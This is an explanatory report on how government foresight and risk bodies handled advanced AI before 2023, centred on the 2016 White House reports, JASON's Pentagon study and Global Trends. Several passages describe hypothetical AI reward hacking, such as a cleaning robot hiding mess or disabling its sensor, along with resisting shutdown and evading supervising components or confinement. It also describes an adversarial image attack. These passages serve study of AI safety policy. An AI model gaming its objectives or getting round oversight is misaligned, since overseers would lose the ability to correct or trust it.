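# How government foresight and risk planning treated advanced AI before 2023

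## What foresight bodies and risk planners do

Governments use strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, to inform present decisions without claiming to know which future will happen. Many governments also do risk planning, in which officials list the disasters that could hit the country and decide who would deal with each one.

In the decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, foresight bodies and risk planners in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United Nations had to decide what to write about artificial intelligence (AI), including the possibility of systems far more capable than any at the time. What they wrote depended a good deal on the kind of document, because different kinds have different rules about who requests them, who reads them and whether they may include recommendations.

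### Four kinds of official work

Trend and scenario reports look furthest ahead. Their main producer in the United States has been the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior intelligence analysts that dates from 1979. The council describes itself in *Who We Are* as a "bridge between the intelligence and policy communities". Most of its work is secret, but every four years from 1997 to 2021 it published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report on the next two decades. According to the foreword to the 2021 edition, the report is meant for policymakers early in each administration, when they are drafting national security strategy. The council's staff choose the method and write the analysis themselves, after consulting widely.

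That edition began with forces its writers thought they could project with reasonable confidence from data: demographics, environment, economics and technology. It went on to how people and states might respond, and ended with five scenarios for 2040, which the writers built by combining the main uncertainties. A technology with no track record fits awkwardly into such a scheme. There is little data to project, and in the scenarios it competes for space with every other uncertainty. The writers also ruled out advice: "we do not advocate policy positions or preferences". (The restriction is the council's own. A UN Secretary-General or the European Commission can attach proposals to a foresight paper.)

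In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, abolished the group that wrote Global Trends. ODNI alleged that a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to promote a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Former officials told the New York Times that the group was abolished because the material on climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Both explanations describe a conflict with policy, although the report did not recommend any policies.

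Technology assessment examines the effects of a single technology. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines it as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Members and committees of Congress often request assessments, which they use to write laws, direct research money or prepare a national strategy. A statute can also require an assessment, and the head of GAO can start one. A remote danger is therefore assessed only if someone in Congress or the head of GAO wants it to be.

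GAO's auditors often make recommendations, but its technology assessors are allowed to offer only "policy options", which are addressed to policymakers in general and don't endorse a particular course. Congress created a specialist agency for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counted 16 assessments from GAO between 2002 and 2019, or about one a year across all of science and technology. In 2019 GAO formed a new science team and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The European Parliament's counterpart is STOA, a panel of members that commissions studies from outside researchers.

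National risk assessment focuses on emergencies. In the UK, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious acute risks, meaning those that strike as events rather than build up over years. It publishes a National Risk Register alongside it. Officials and emergency planners work from the classified version. The register also serves businesses and the public, and now has a plain-language companion, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

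For each risk, officials or their scientific advisers write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after they exclude highly unlikely ones. The register does not recommend policy, but the Cabinet Office assigns each risk to a lead department, which must then consider prevention, preparation, response and recovery. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) notes that lead departments do not automatically receive extra money for this work.

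Legislatures and governments write laws and plans for extreme risks (risks of widespread damage to many aspects of society), which officials must carry out rather than treat as advice. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in the United States. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of such risks and report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that. A parliamentary inquiry can help prepare such measures. The committee calls witnesses, publishes its conclusions and can recommend anything, but the government is free to refuse.

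### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. For example, the same program could draft a contract and then plan a chemistry experiment without its makers rebuilding it in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, such as a system that could beat the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work.

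*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation about to make AI risk a priority, and he wanted a term that would cover systems lacking many human abilities. One of his examples is AI that speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. He would also count AI that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

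Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. This is plausible, because speechwriters compare many inventions to the industrial revolution, whereas Karnofsky used the comparison to mean a permanent change in the nature of civilisation. Officials who borrow the comparison in a document may mean either.

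Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. If a hospital tells a system to cut waiting times, for example, the system could meet the target by striking patients off the list, which nobody wanted.

The two remaining terms concern the size of a disaster. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* now defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt. The same title defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction, for example from a large enough asteroid.

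Researchers in the field usually define existential risk more broadly, to include any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Unlike the statute, they would count a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk studies, argues that the field's abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions, which can affect which risks people rank first and what policies they recommend. The objection has some force because, while extinction is a fact one could check, deciding which other futures count as ruined prospects requires a view of what a good future is.

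### What an official could have seen by 2022

Deep learning, the technique behind the decade's advances, trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, whereas older programs followed handwritten rules. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to win ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. In May 2016 Karnofsky cited the investment that followed, including Google's $500 million purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind, a $1 billion commitment from OpenAI's funders, and new laboratories at Facebook and Baidu.

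Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced general readers to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In outline, the argument is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, and that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve whatever goal it had. If that goal differed even slightly from what people wanted, a system much more capable than they are could therefore end up working against them, and they might not get a second chance to correct it.

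In 2016, an official could find rough estimates of when advanced AI might arrive and quote experts on both sides of whether to worry about it. In a survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller published in 2014, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky thought this was the most useful survey available but still distrusted it, because he believed the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had likened worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. A risk planner would not consider a 10 percent chance over twenty years small, but Karnofsky's estimate was for the arrival of the technology,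 not for harm from it.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected it to take another decade for a program to beat a top player. Sceptics could fairly object that AlphaGo could only play Go.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was harder to dismiss on that ground. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI published the paper openly but at first gave only selected users access to the model, so most officials would have had to seek it out. When ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, anyone with a browser could try it, and one widely quoted estimate put its users at 100 million within about two months.

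### How far a risk gets

The official papers on any danger allow a rough judgement of how far it has got with a government. There are six steps:

1. Absent: the papers leave the danger out.
2. Mentioned: a sentence or two names it and moves on.
3. Argued about: officials or their witnesses give reasons for taking it seriously, or for not doing so.
4. Developed into a scenario: someone has written down what would happen, to whom, and for how long.
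5. Given a likelihood or an impact: officials have attached a number or a band.
6. Turned into a duty, a plan or a budget: somebody has to act, or has money to act with.

For AI, the danger in question is catastrophe on the scale of the global catastrophic and existential risks defined above. A long chapter on job losses or biased algorithms does not move a document past the first step.

Severe space weather has been through all six in the UK. It consists of eruptions on the Sun that disturb the Earth's magnetic field and upper atmosphere and can disable power grids, satellites and radio. The national risk assessment did not cover it until 2010, although scientists had studied it for a long time. The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, had disrupted telegraphs, and a storm in 1989 had cut off power to six million people in Canada for nine hours.

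That changed in April 2010, when ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace. Reviewers concluded that Britain would have suffered far less if the risk assessment had used existing scientific knowledge. Hapgood, Angling and colleagues (2021) recount in *Development of space weather reasonable worst-case scenarios for the UK national risk* how the reviewers then asked which other natural hazards the assessment had missed. Space weather soon came up, which put it on the second step.

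Within months, on 10 November 2010, a House of Commons committee heard from Mike Hapgood, the paper's lead author, and from the engineer Paul Cannon and National Grid's director of network operations, according to the UK Parliament's *Space weather events* (2010). The hearing was part of a wider inquiry into scientific advice in emergencies. The UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011) lists the other case studies as swine flu, volcanic ash and cyber attacks.

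Space weather scenarios took longer to produce. An independent expert group formed in autumn 2010 and published its first set in 2012. Each scenario concerns one kind of infrastructure, such as the power grid. The group identifies the physical conditions that cause damage, gives the worst values expected about once a century, estimates how wide an area they would cover and for how long, and grades the evidence. Hapgood and colleagues stress that planners have to treat the scenarios as a set, because one storm would cause many of them almost at once. The group has kept revising the scenarios, and STFC's *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026) includes new modelling of how solar storms drive currents through Britain's electricity network.

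For the fifth step, the government estimated in 2025 that a severe space weather event had a 5–25 percent chance of happening within five years, the second-highest of the five likelihood bands in the Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather* entry. In 2022 the Met Office, the national weather service, had estimated the cost to the UK at about £9 billion. The National Audit Office regards that figure as uncertain, partly because it is not well understood how transport would cope with short interruptions to satellite navigation.

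The sixth step happened piecemeal, and parts of it happened early. The Met Office opened a space weather forecasting centre in 2014, and its budget had reached about £6.7 million by 2025–26. The government published a preparedness strategy in 2015 and a new one in 2021. The 2021 strategy made 12 commitments but set no target level of resilience, estimated no costs and brought no new money. The UK has since committed around £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that should improve forecasts after its planned launch in 2031, but the government does not know how much it spends on space weather in total. In 2023 and 2024 the energy department, which was coordinating the work, asked other departments how they would respond to a storm and got limited replies. The science department formally took over coordination in December 2025, fourteen years after space weather entered the risk register.

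## The 2016 White House reports and the plan for AI research

In October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the White House published a report on AI and a plan for federal AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covers drones, criminal sentencing, jobs and weapons. About half a page discusses whether machines could one day surpass people and drive them extinct, and the report concludes that this possibility should have little effect on current policy.

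The council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In May 2016 it set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Between May and July the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people attended. In June the office also invited written comments and received 161.

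The subcommittee wrote the report, and the council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, signed the cover letter. Unlike the intelligence analysts who wrote Global Trends, these officials could recommend policy, and their recommendations ranged from air traffic control to university teaching.

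Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. One speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of a new paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The paper describes five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. It might knock over a vase to clean faster. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or disable its own vision. It might throw away the wrong things because it can only occasionally ask the owners. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. It might also bring habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office.

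Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that because these systems were so opaque, the best protection for now was to list possible bad outcomes and test for each one. Such a list only covers failures that somebody has thought of. The officials gave their own example of a photo-captioning program that had tested well overall but labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas. Other participants wanted AI developers to learn from the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants.

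### What the public told the White House

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, quotes many of the written comments on long-term risk in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI selected comments on safety and long-term outcomes, so the extracts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was among all 161 comments.

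Nick Bostrom, whose book had done much to spread the worry, replied for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He proposed four research topics that he thought were ready to start:

- Scalable oversight: keeping a learning system on course when people can rarely check its work.
- Interruptibility: removing any incentive for a system to resist when people try to stop it.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a destructive way, for example by causing problems so that it can collect a reward for solving them.
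- Value learning: working out what users want without direct feedback from them, even when they don't behave rationally.

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that researchers were concerned that a system might pursue its programmed goals too well when those goals were not quite what its makers intended. He said this concern had little to do with Hollywood films in which machines become conscious and rebel. He asked for research on safety and control and for incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other, and he advised against broad regulation. His colleague Andrew Critch thought that machine-learning researchers should copy security professionals, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers start early on building systems that learn what their users want.

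The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, replied that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. It thought that AlphaGo and similar successes had misled people into thinking machines already had general intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. It complained that the media relied on "celebrity non-experts", and warned that exaggerated hopes could lead people to use AI carelessly and then turn against AI research.

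The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language because nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI. The Center was right that no credible estimate existed, but that may only mean that nobody had done the work, as with space weather in the UK before 2010. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as based on the assumption that machines can become sentient. Soares's argument does not depend on that assumption, only on a badly specified goal.

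AAAI called for urgent safety research and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could no longer supervise them, as in high-speed financial trading. But it disagreed with MIRI over whether very capable AI would be a special case. In AAAI's view, losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine, so researchers could learn much from existing safety engineering. Critch expected a powerful enough system to find clever ways around its constraints, which a bridge or a power plant does not do. If he was right, methods that work for ordinary machines could fail for the most capable AI systems.

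### The argument for leaving policy alone

The officials used "General AI" for what most researchers call AGI, and they noted that decades of attempts to reach it by extending narrower systems had made little headway. The Committee on Technology shared the consensus of private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. In their cover letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within twenty years. A footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. It also included the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which ended up taking forty years.

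The officials then described the feared outcome, in which a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far ahead of people. If computers also controlled many critical systems, people could lose control of their future or even die out. The officials did not explain how machines would come to control those systems, what would go wrong first or how long it would take. They doubted that machine intelligence would rise that quickly, and thought it could just as plausibly keep increasing gradually after passing the human level. They also pointed out that the story was common in science fiction, but that has no bearing on whether it could happen.

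This discussion of the danger reaches the third of the six steps described earlier, where officials argue about a risk, but it only sketches a scenario. The phrase "very unlikely" does not qualify as the fifth step because it describes the arrival of General AI rather than the harm.

The officials wrote that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. On this view, the government didn't need to settle whether the fears were right. The officials allowed that harmful superintelligence deserved "some attention", but didn't want it to be the main driver of policy.

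### Where the policies would differ

The claim is well supported for safety research and security. A company that sells cleaning robots wants them to remove dirt rather than hide it, and someone who fears superintelligence wants a solution to the same problem on a larger scale. Both a bank and someone with that fear benefit if attackers cannot corrupt the data a system learns from. The public comments support the officials on this point. Two of Bostrom's four topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are also on the list of cleaning-robot problems, and the X laboratory, formerly Google X, endorsed that list as a guide to building better products. MIRI and the sceptics even agreed that the government should not regulate AI broadly yet.

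The claim is weaker for monitoring. A government that dismissed the fears would still follow AI for economic and military reasons, but it could rely on published papers and what companies chose to tell it. A government that took the fears seriously would want the right to inspect the most capable systems, because a developer might not recognise a dangerous system or might have reasons not to report it.

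The claim that policies should be the same whether or not the danger is real is weakest for preparations that take a long time. An international agreement, a staff of government testers or the legal power to halt a dangerous project could each take years to set up, and nobody would start on them for a danger they considered imaginary. The UK took five years to produce a strategy even for space weather, a danger with a documented history. The officials could reply that General AI was decades away, so a later government would have time, but then their claim depends on the forecast. An official who thought General AI might arrive in fifteen years should already have been working on anything that takes fifteen years to build.

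People who wanted the same research could still disagree about how much of it to fund and how fast AI should advance. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The officials recommended a steady increase in spending on basic AI research. That is sensible if the only risk is slow economic growth, but if the fears about advanced AI are justified, safety research has to keep pace with other AI research. The officials did not propose a balance between the two.

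### Milestones, forecasts and monitoring

Watching for General AI was the main thing the officials proposed to do about it. At the workshops and related meetings they had asked researchers how a government could tell that it was approaching, and they grouped the answers into three kinds of milestone:

1. Success at broader, less structured tasks. The example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
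2. A single method that could handle a range of problems for which researchers had previously needed several.
3. A solution to a specific technical challenge, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to others. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

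These were useful descriptions of what to look for, and GPT-3, four years later, was an obvious candidate for the third. But they were not thresholds an official could check, and the report set out no response to any of them. If a laboratory had announced a fully capable housecleaning robot in 2018, the subcommittee would have had no agreed next step after reporting it to its superiors.

Three recommendations covered monitoring. The subcommittee was to follow developments in AI and report regularly to senior leaders, especially on milestones. The government was to monitor progress in other countries. Companies were to keep the government informed, including when they expected to reach a milestone soon. The officials recognized that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow, but they left disclosure voluntary.

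The officials suggested forecasting AI progress by surveying experts often enough to see opinions change, running prediction markets that pay for accuracy, and analysing trends in publications and patents. They cited the 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which 80 percent of respondents expected human-level AI eventually and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. They called these predictions highly uncertain.

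Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with the cover letter. If a 50 percent chance by 2040 was a fair estimate, the chance by 2036 could hardly be negligible, and the median leading researcher in the survey gave a 10 percent chance by 2024. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the survey's test covered only most human professions, and a machine could pass it and still fall short of what the officials meant by General AI. The officials did not discuss this difference.

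Their evidence on past forecasts was discouraging. A large review found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review, of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, found that most placed General AI within twenty years of the date they were made. These findings are a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that General AI is close. They are also a reason to distrust confident statements that it will not arrive within twenty years, since those are forecasts more than ten years ahead.

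President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted at length. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security problems, but he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If that took three to five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". He assumed that the signs would appear well before the danger and that someone in government would still be watching for them.

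### How readers took the report

MIRI called the report very promising and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. Readers with other interests could miss AGI entirely. For example, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy listed the report's concerns as privacy, fairness, safety, and jobs and the economy, and did not mention superintelligence.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) objected to a line in the executive summary that compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He compared AI instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew AI would matter more than their comparison implied but did not want to alarm the public. His criticism is a little unfair, because the line comes from a passage on the benefits of AI, and the officials discussed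 human extinction a few pages later.

Hibbard reasoned that AI could make power more unequal. People today have brains of roughly similar ability, but artificial brains could vary in size as much as buildings do. If wealth depended on intelligence, and intelligence on how large a brain one could afford, the gap between the rich and everyone else would keep growing. Eventually, he argued, ordinary people would not understand the language the most intelligent minds used to discuss policy. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government to search for powerful AI systems around the world as it does for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

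He conceded that openness could teach criminals how to build harmful AI, but argued that secrecy had already let Volkswagen hide emissions-test cheating in its proprietary software. Whatever its merits, his proposal is a counterexample to the officials' claim about policy, because few governments would pay for a worldwide search for powerful AI systems unless they thought the fears might be justified.

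### The research plan and its updates

The companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), goes further than the report in setting research priorities. It sets out seven strategies for federally funded research, concentrating on areas that industry was unlikely to pay for. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the research agency that serves the intelligence services, chaired the task force that wrote it.

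The fourth strategy concerns safety and security. Among the difficulties it lists is "goal misspecification", which means that the goals in a program may not match what the programmer intended, because human goals are hard to translate into instructions for a computer. The strategy ends with a short passage headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". AI systems might eventually become able to rewrite much of their own software, the task force wrote, and keeping them safe would require research on four problems:

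- designing systems that check whether their own behaviour still fits their designers' original goals;
- confining a system so that nobody can release it while evaluators are still examining it;
- enabling a system to infer the values, goals or intentions of its users;
- building values into a system in such a way that one can prove it will keep them when it modifies itself.

This is close to what Bostrom and MIRI were asking for, and the task force cited a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. The passage is also hard to reconcile with the argument in the companion report. A company that makes cleaning robots has little use for a proof that its product will keep its values after rewriting its own code, and such research mainly matters to people who think the long-term fears could be justified. Elsewhere in the plan, the task force called for research towards general-purpose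 AI, which it said most researchers believed was still decades away. It did not say whether work on confinement or values should come first.

The plan did not include a budget. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the task force described priorities for such spending without specifying how much each should receive. Its two recommendations were to develop a framework for carrying out the plan and to study the research workforce.

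In the main report, officials recommended that the president's staff publish a study of automation and employment by the end of the year. The White House released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. Nobody received a similar deadline for long-term safety, and the administration left office a month later.

The Trump administration updated the plan. In February 2019 the president signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, which provides the background to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing. The Computing Community Consortium (2019) listed the update's eight strategies. The fourth was still "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", as in 2016.

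NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes what federal agencies did to advance AI research in those years, but the plan's categories are too broad to identify spending on long-term safety. The fourth strategy, for example, would cover both a project to stop people fooling face-recognition cameras and one to confine a self-modifying system. It is unclear whether any agency funded a programme on the four long-term problems.

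The Biden administration published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Its fourth strategy mentions "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, which might come about "through self-modifying AI or other means". The 2016 passage had described self-modifying systems without mentioning any catastrophe. The update also warns that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large-scale harm nobody can currently predict. Another long-term risk it lists is specification gaming, in which a system learns to hit its numerical targets without doing the task, as when a cleaning robot hides the mess.

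The research agenda became less specific as the language about danger became stronger. The 2016 plan listed four problems to work on, while the 2023 plan said only that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. The idea of alignment also broadened. In 2016, the passage on long-term safety was about getting a system to infer and keep its users' goals. In the 2023 chapter on ethics, "values-aligned" design means building systems that respect social values such as privacy, fairness and accountability. Those are reasonable aims for a hiring or medical program, but a system could satisfy them in every test and still have a goal that its makers did not intend.

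## Intelligence and defence trend reports

In the summer of 2016, while the White House was holding its AI workshops, the Pentagon asked JASON whether AGI was within reach. JASON is an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. The panel replied in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AGI was not close and deserved only a modest share of the Pentagon's research money. Four years later, the National Intelligence Council named "runaway AI" as an existential risk in its report on the world of 2040. The report has one sentence on the idea, and AI does not cause the events in any of its five scenarios.

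### What the Pentagon asked JASON

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which sponsored the study, wanted AGI. Its officials wrote that existing robots worked reasonably well in orderly settings but coped badly with the uncertain, open-ended ones that matter most to the military. To build machines that could handle those, they argued, "we must develop the science base" for AGI. They put four questions to JASON, which answered each of them briefly:

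1. Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire and organise knowledge in general? "Generally speaking, no." Progress was rapid but still came one domain at a time.
2. Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain, partly unknown settings? They could in some, such as city streets for self-driving cars, but this progress had not come from creating elements of general intelligence.
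3. Did scientists understand social thinking well enough to build systems that users would trust, and that could represent users' goals and plans? JASON answered no on trust, but saw considerable potential on goals and plans.
4. Could anyone verify that such systems would do what people wanted? The methods for checking were immature.

The fourth question referred to an open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others had signed in January 2015. It was the only one of the four about control, and it concerned machines the officials hoped to build. The officials did not ask JASON how likely a catastrophe was or what one would look like.

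### Why JASON set AGI aside

JASON wrote that, to most computer scientists, the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". Its main reason was that the fears concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a small area of research, while the recent advances had come from deep learning. AGI researchers wanted machines with general abilities and long-term goals of their own, whereas deep learning worked on particular tasks, usually after training on large sets of labelled examples. JASON saw a revolution in AI but no sign of a similar one in AGI.

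JASON supported this with the history of games. In July 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with a huge search through possible moves and a great deal of trial and error. JASON found no breakthrough in general machine cognition there, and AlphaGo had won without the general intelligence that people thought Go required.

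JASON also thought that the word "autonomous" misled people. One of its examples was a South Korean sentry robot that can ask a stranger for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. The robot is autonomous in that it follows a rule without a person's help, but it does not set its own goals, and JASON wrote that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards doing so.

These are good reasons to think that AGI was not imminent in 2016, but they don't rebut Hawking's claim that the development of "full" artificial intelligence could end the human race. For that, JASON would have needed a reason to think that AGI would never arrive, or that it would be harmless if it did. The Stanford panel of prominent AI researchers that JASON quoted was more careful. It had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind", and its study covered only the years to 2030.

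JASON also recorded some evidence against its own position. No machine could then discuss whether a passer-by in one of JASON's illustrations was going to put money in a street musician's bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so plausibly, given enough data on how people behave. It saw no clear line between what computer vision could already do and what still seemed to need general intelligence. It also reported that neural networks became more accurate with greater size and more training data, and that the main limit was computing power. Designers in 2016 kept networks small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of data would take four times as much computing.

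The case for setting AGI aside depended on AGI needing its own breakthrough. If larger networks and more data could produce general abilities, the lack of a revolution in AGI research was poor evidence that AGI was far off. JASON didn't explore this possibility, although it formally found that AI successes kept moving the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI.

JASON's study was also limited to unclassified basic research, and nobody briefed the panel on the Pentagon's own development programmes. But the panel heard a range of opinion on AGI. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force behind the White House research plan, spoke to it in June. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading AI researcher who took the long-term danger seriously, spoke to it in July.

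### Systems that nobody could fully test

JASON was much more worried about whether the military could rely on deep learning. It grouped its concerns under "ilities", an engineers' nickname for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It wrote that deep learning was weak on all of them and that the weakness might be inherent.

It illustrated this with an experiment by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an image-recognition network correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers calculated which small pixel changes would push the network's classification most directly towards "gibbon", and added a faint version of that pattern to the photograph. The photograph still looked the same to a person, but the network now identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

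JASON explained why engineers could not fix such errors one by one. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so the network has to sort points in a space with three million dimensions. The regions that correspond to pandas and gibbons are too intricate for anyone to map, and the network will always get some pockets wrong. What the network has learned is spread over millions or billions of further numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules. Two networks trained in different ways for the same job will probably disagree on rare cases. JASON thought that a weapon, unlike a photo app, probably could not tolerate such disagreement.

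JASON compared deep learning with the early years of software. In a 1990 paper, the computer scientist Mary Shaw had described how a field grows from a craft practised by talented individuals into a commercial trade, and only later into professional engineering based on science. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage. In the meantime, it suggested making the network one component of a larger system, with other components supervising it. It also wanted the Pentagon's testers to look for failures outside the range of expected behaviour.

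This analysis partly supports the people JASON had called uninformed. If engineers can't predict how a network will behave in an unfamiliar situation, the problem gets worse as the network controls more. But a network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon is failing at its task, whereas Hawking and Bostrom feared a system that would be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Supervising components might catch the first kind of failure, but they would be less useful against a system capable enough to get round them. MIRI and the AI societies had disagreed on this point in their comments to the White House.

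After raising worries about reliability, JASON made six recommendations to the Pentagon. It should help turn AI into an engineering discipline, with a focus on "ilities" such as reliability, and keep a group of experts to track the fastest-moving areas, mainly so that it would know what it was buying. It should also label and save its own data for research, give researchers shared computing, and look into specialised AI chips for military devices. Its funding for AGI should be "modest", since using AI to assist people was much more promising. JASON had also found that only large organisations with plenty of data and processors could by then do much of the leading research, which would make it harder for the experts to track.

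JASON's assessment belongs on the third of the six steps because it gave reasons, most of them against taking the danger seriously. Readers could easily draw a stronger conclusion than JASON did. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a judgement about the state of research in 2016 as an assurance about the future.

### Who shaped Global Trends

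The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports had to fit AI into a picture of the whole world, whereas JASON answered a question about one technology. The council's Strategic Futures Group, which could not recommend policy, produced the last edition, *Global Trends 2040* (2021).

In the report's acknowledgements, the National Intelligence Council thanks fourteen institutions, including the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and Oxford Economics, for research and commissioned assessments. Contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises on the main uncertainties, and the State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of workshops with outside experts. John Ikenberry, a Princeton international relations scholar, co-led workshops and gave advice over three years. The council also talked to business leaders in Asia, civil society organisations in Africa and high-school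 students in Washington.

None of the fourteen institutions specialises in AI safety. The writers had access to people who knew the subject, since Jason Matheny, Parker's co-chair on the White House research plan, was one of the experts who reviewed or contributed to early drafts. But most of the scholars who worked with Ikenberry study states and the relations between them, and the finished report mainly covers the same topics.

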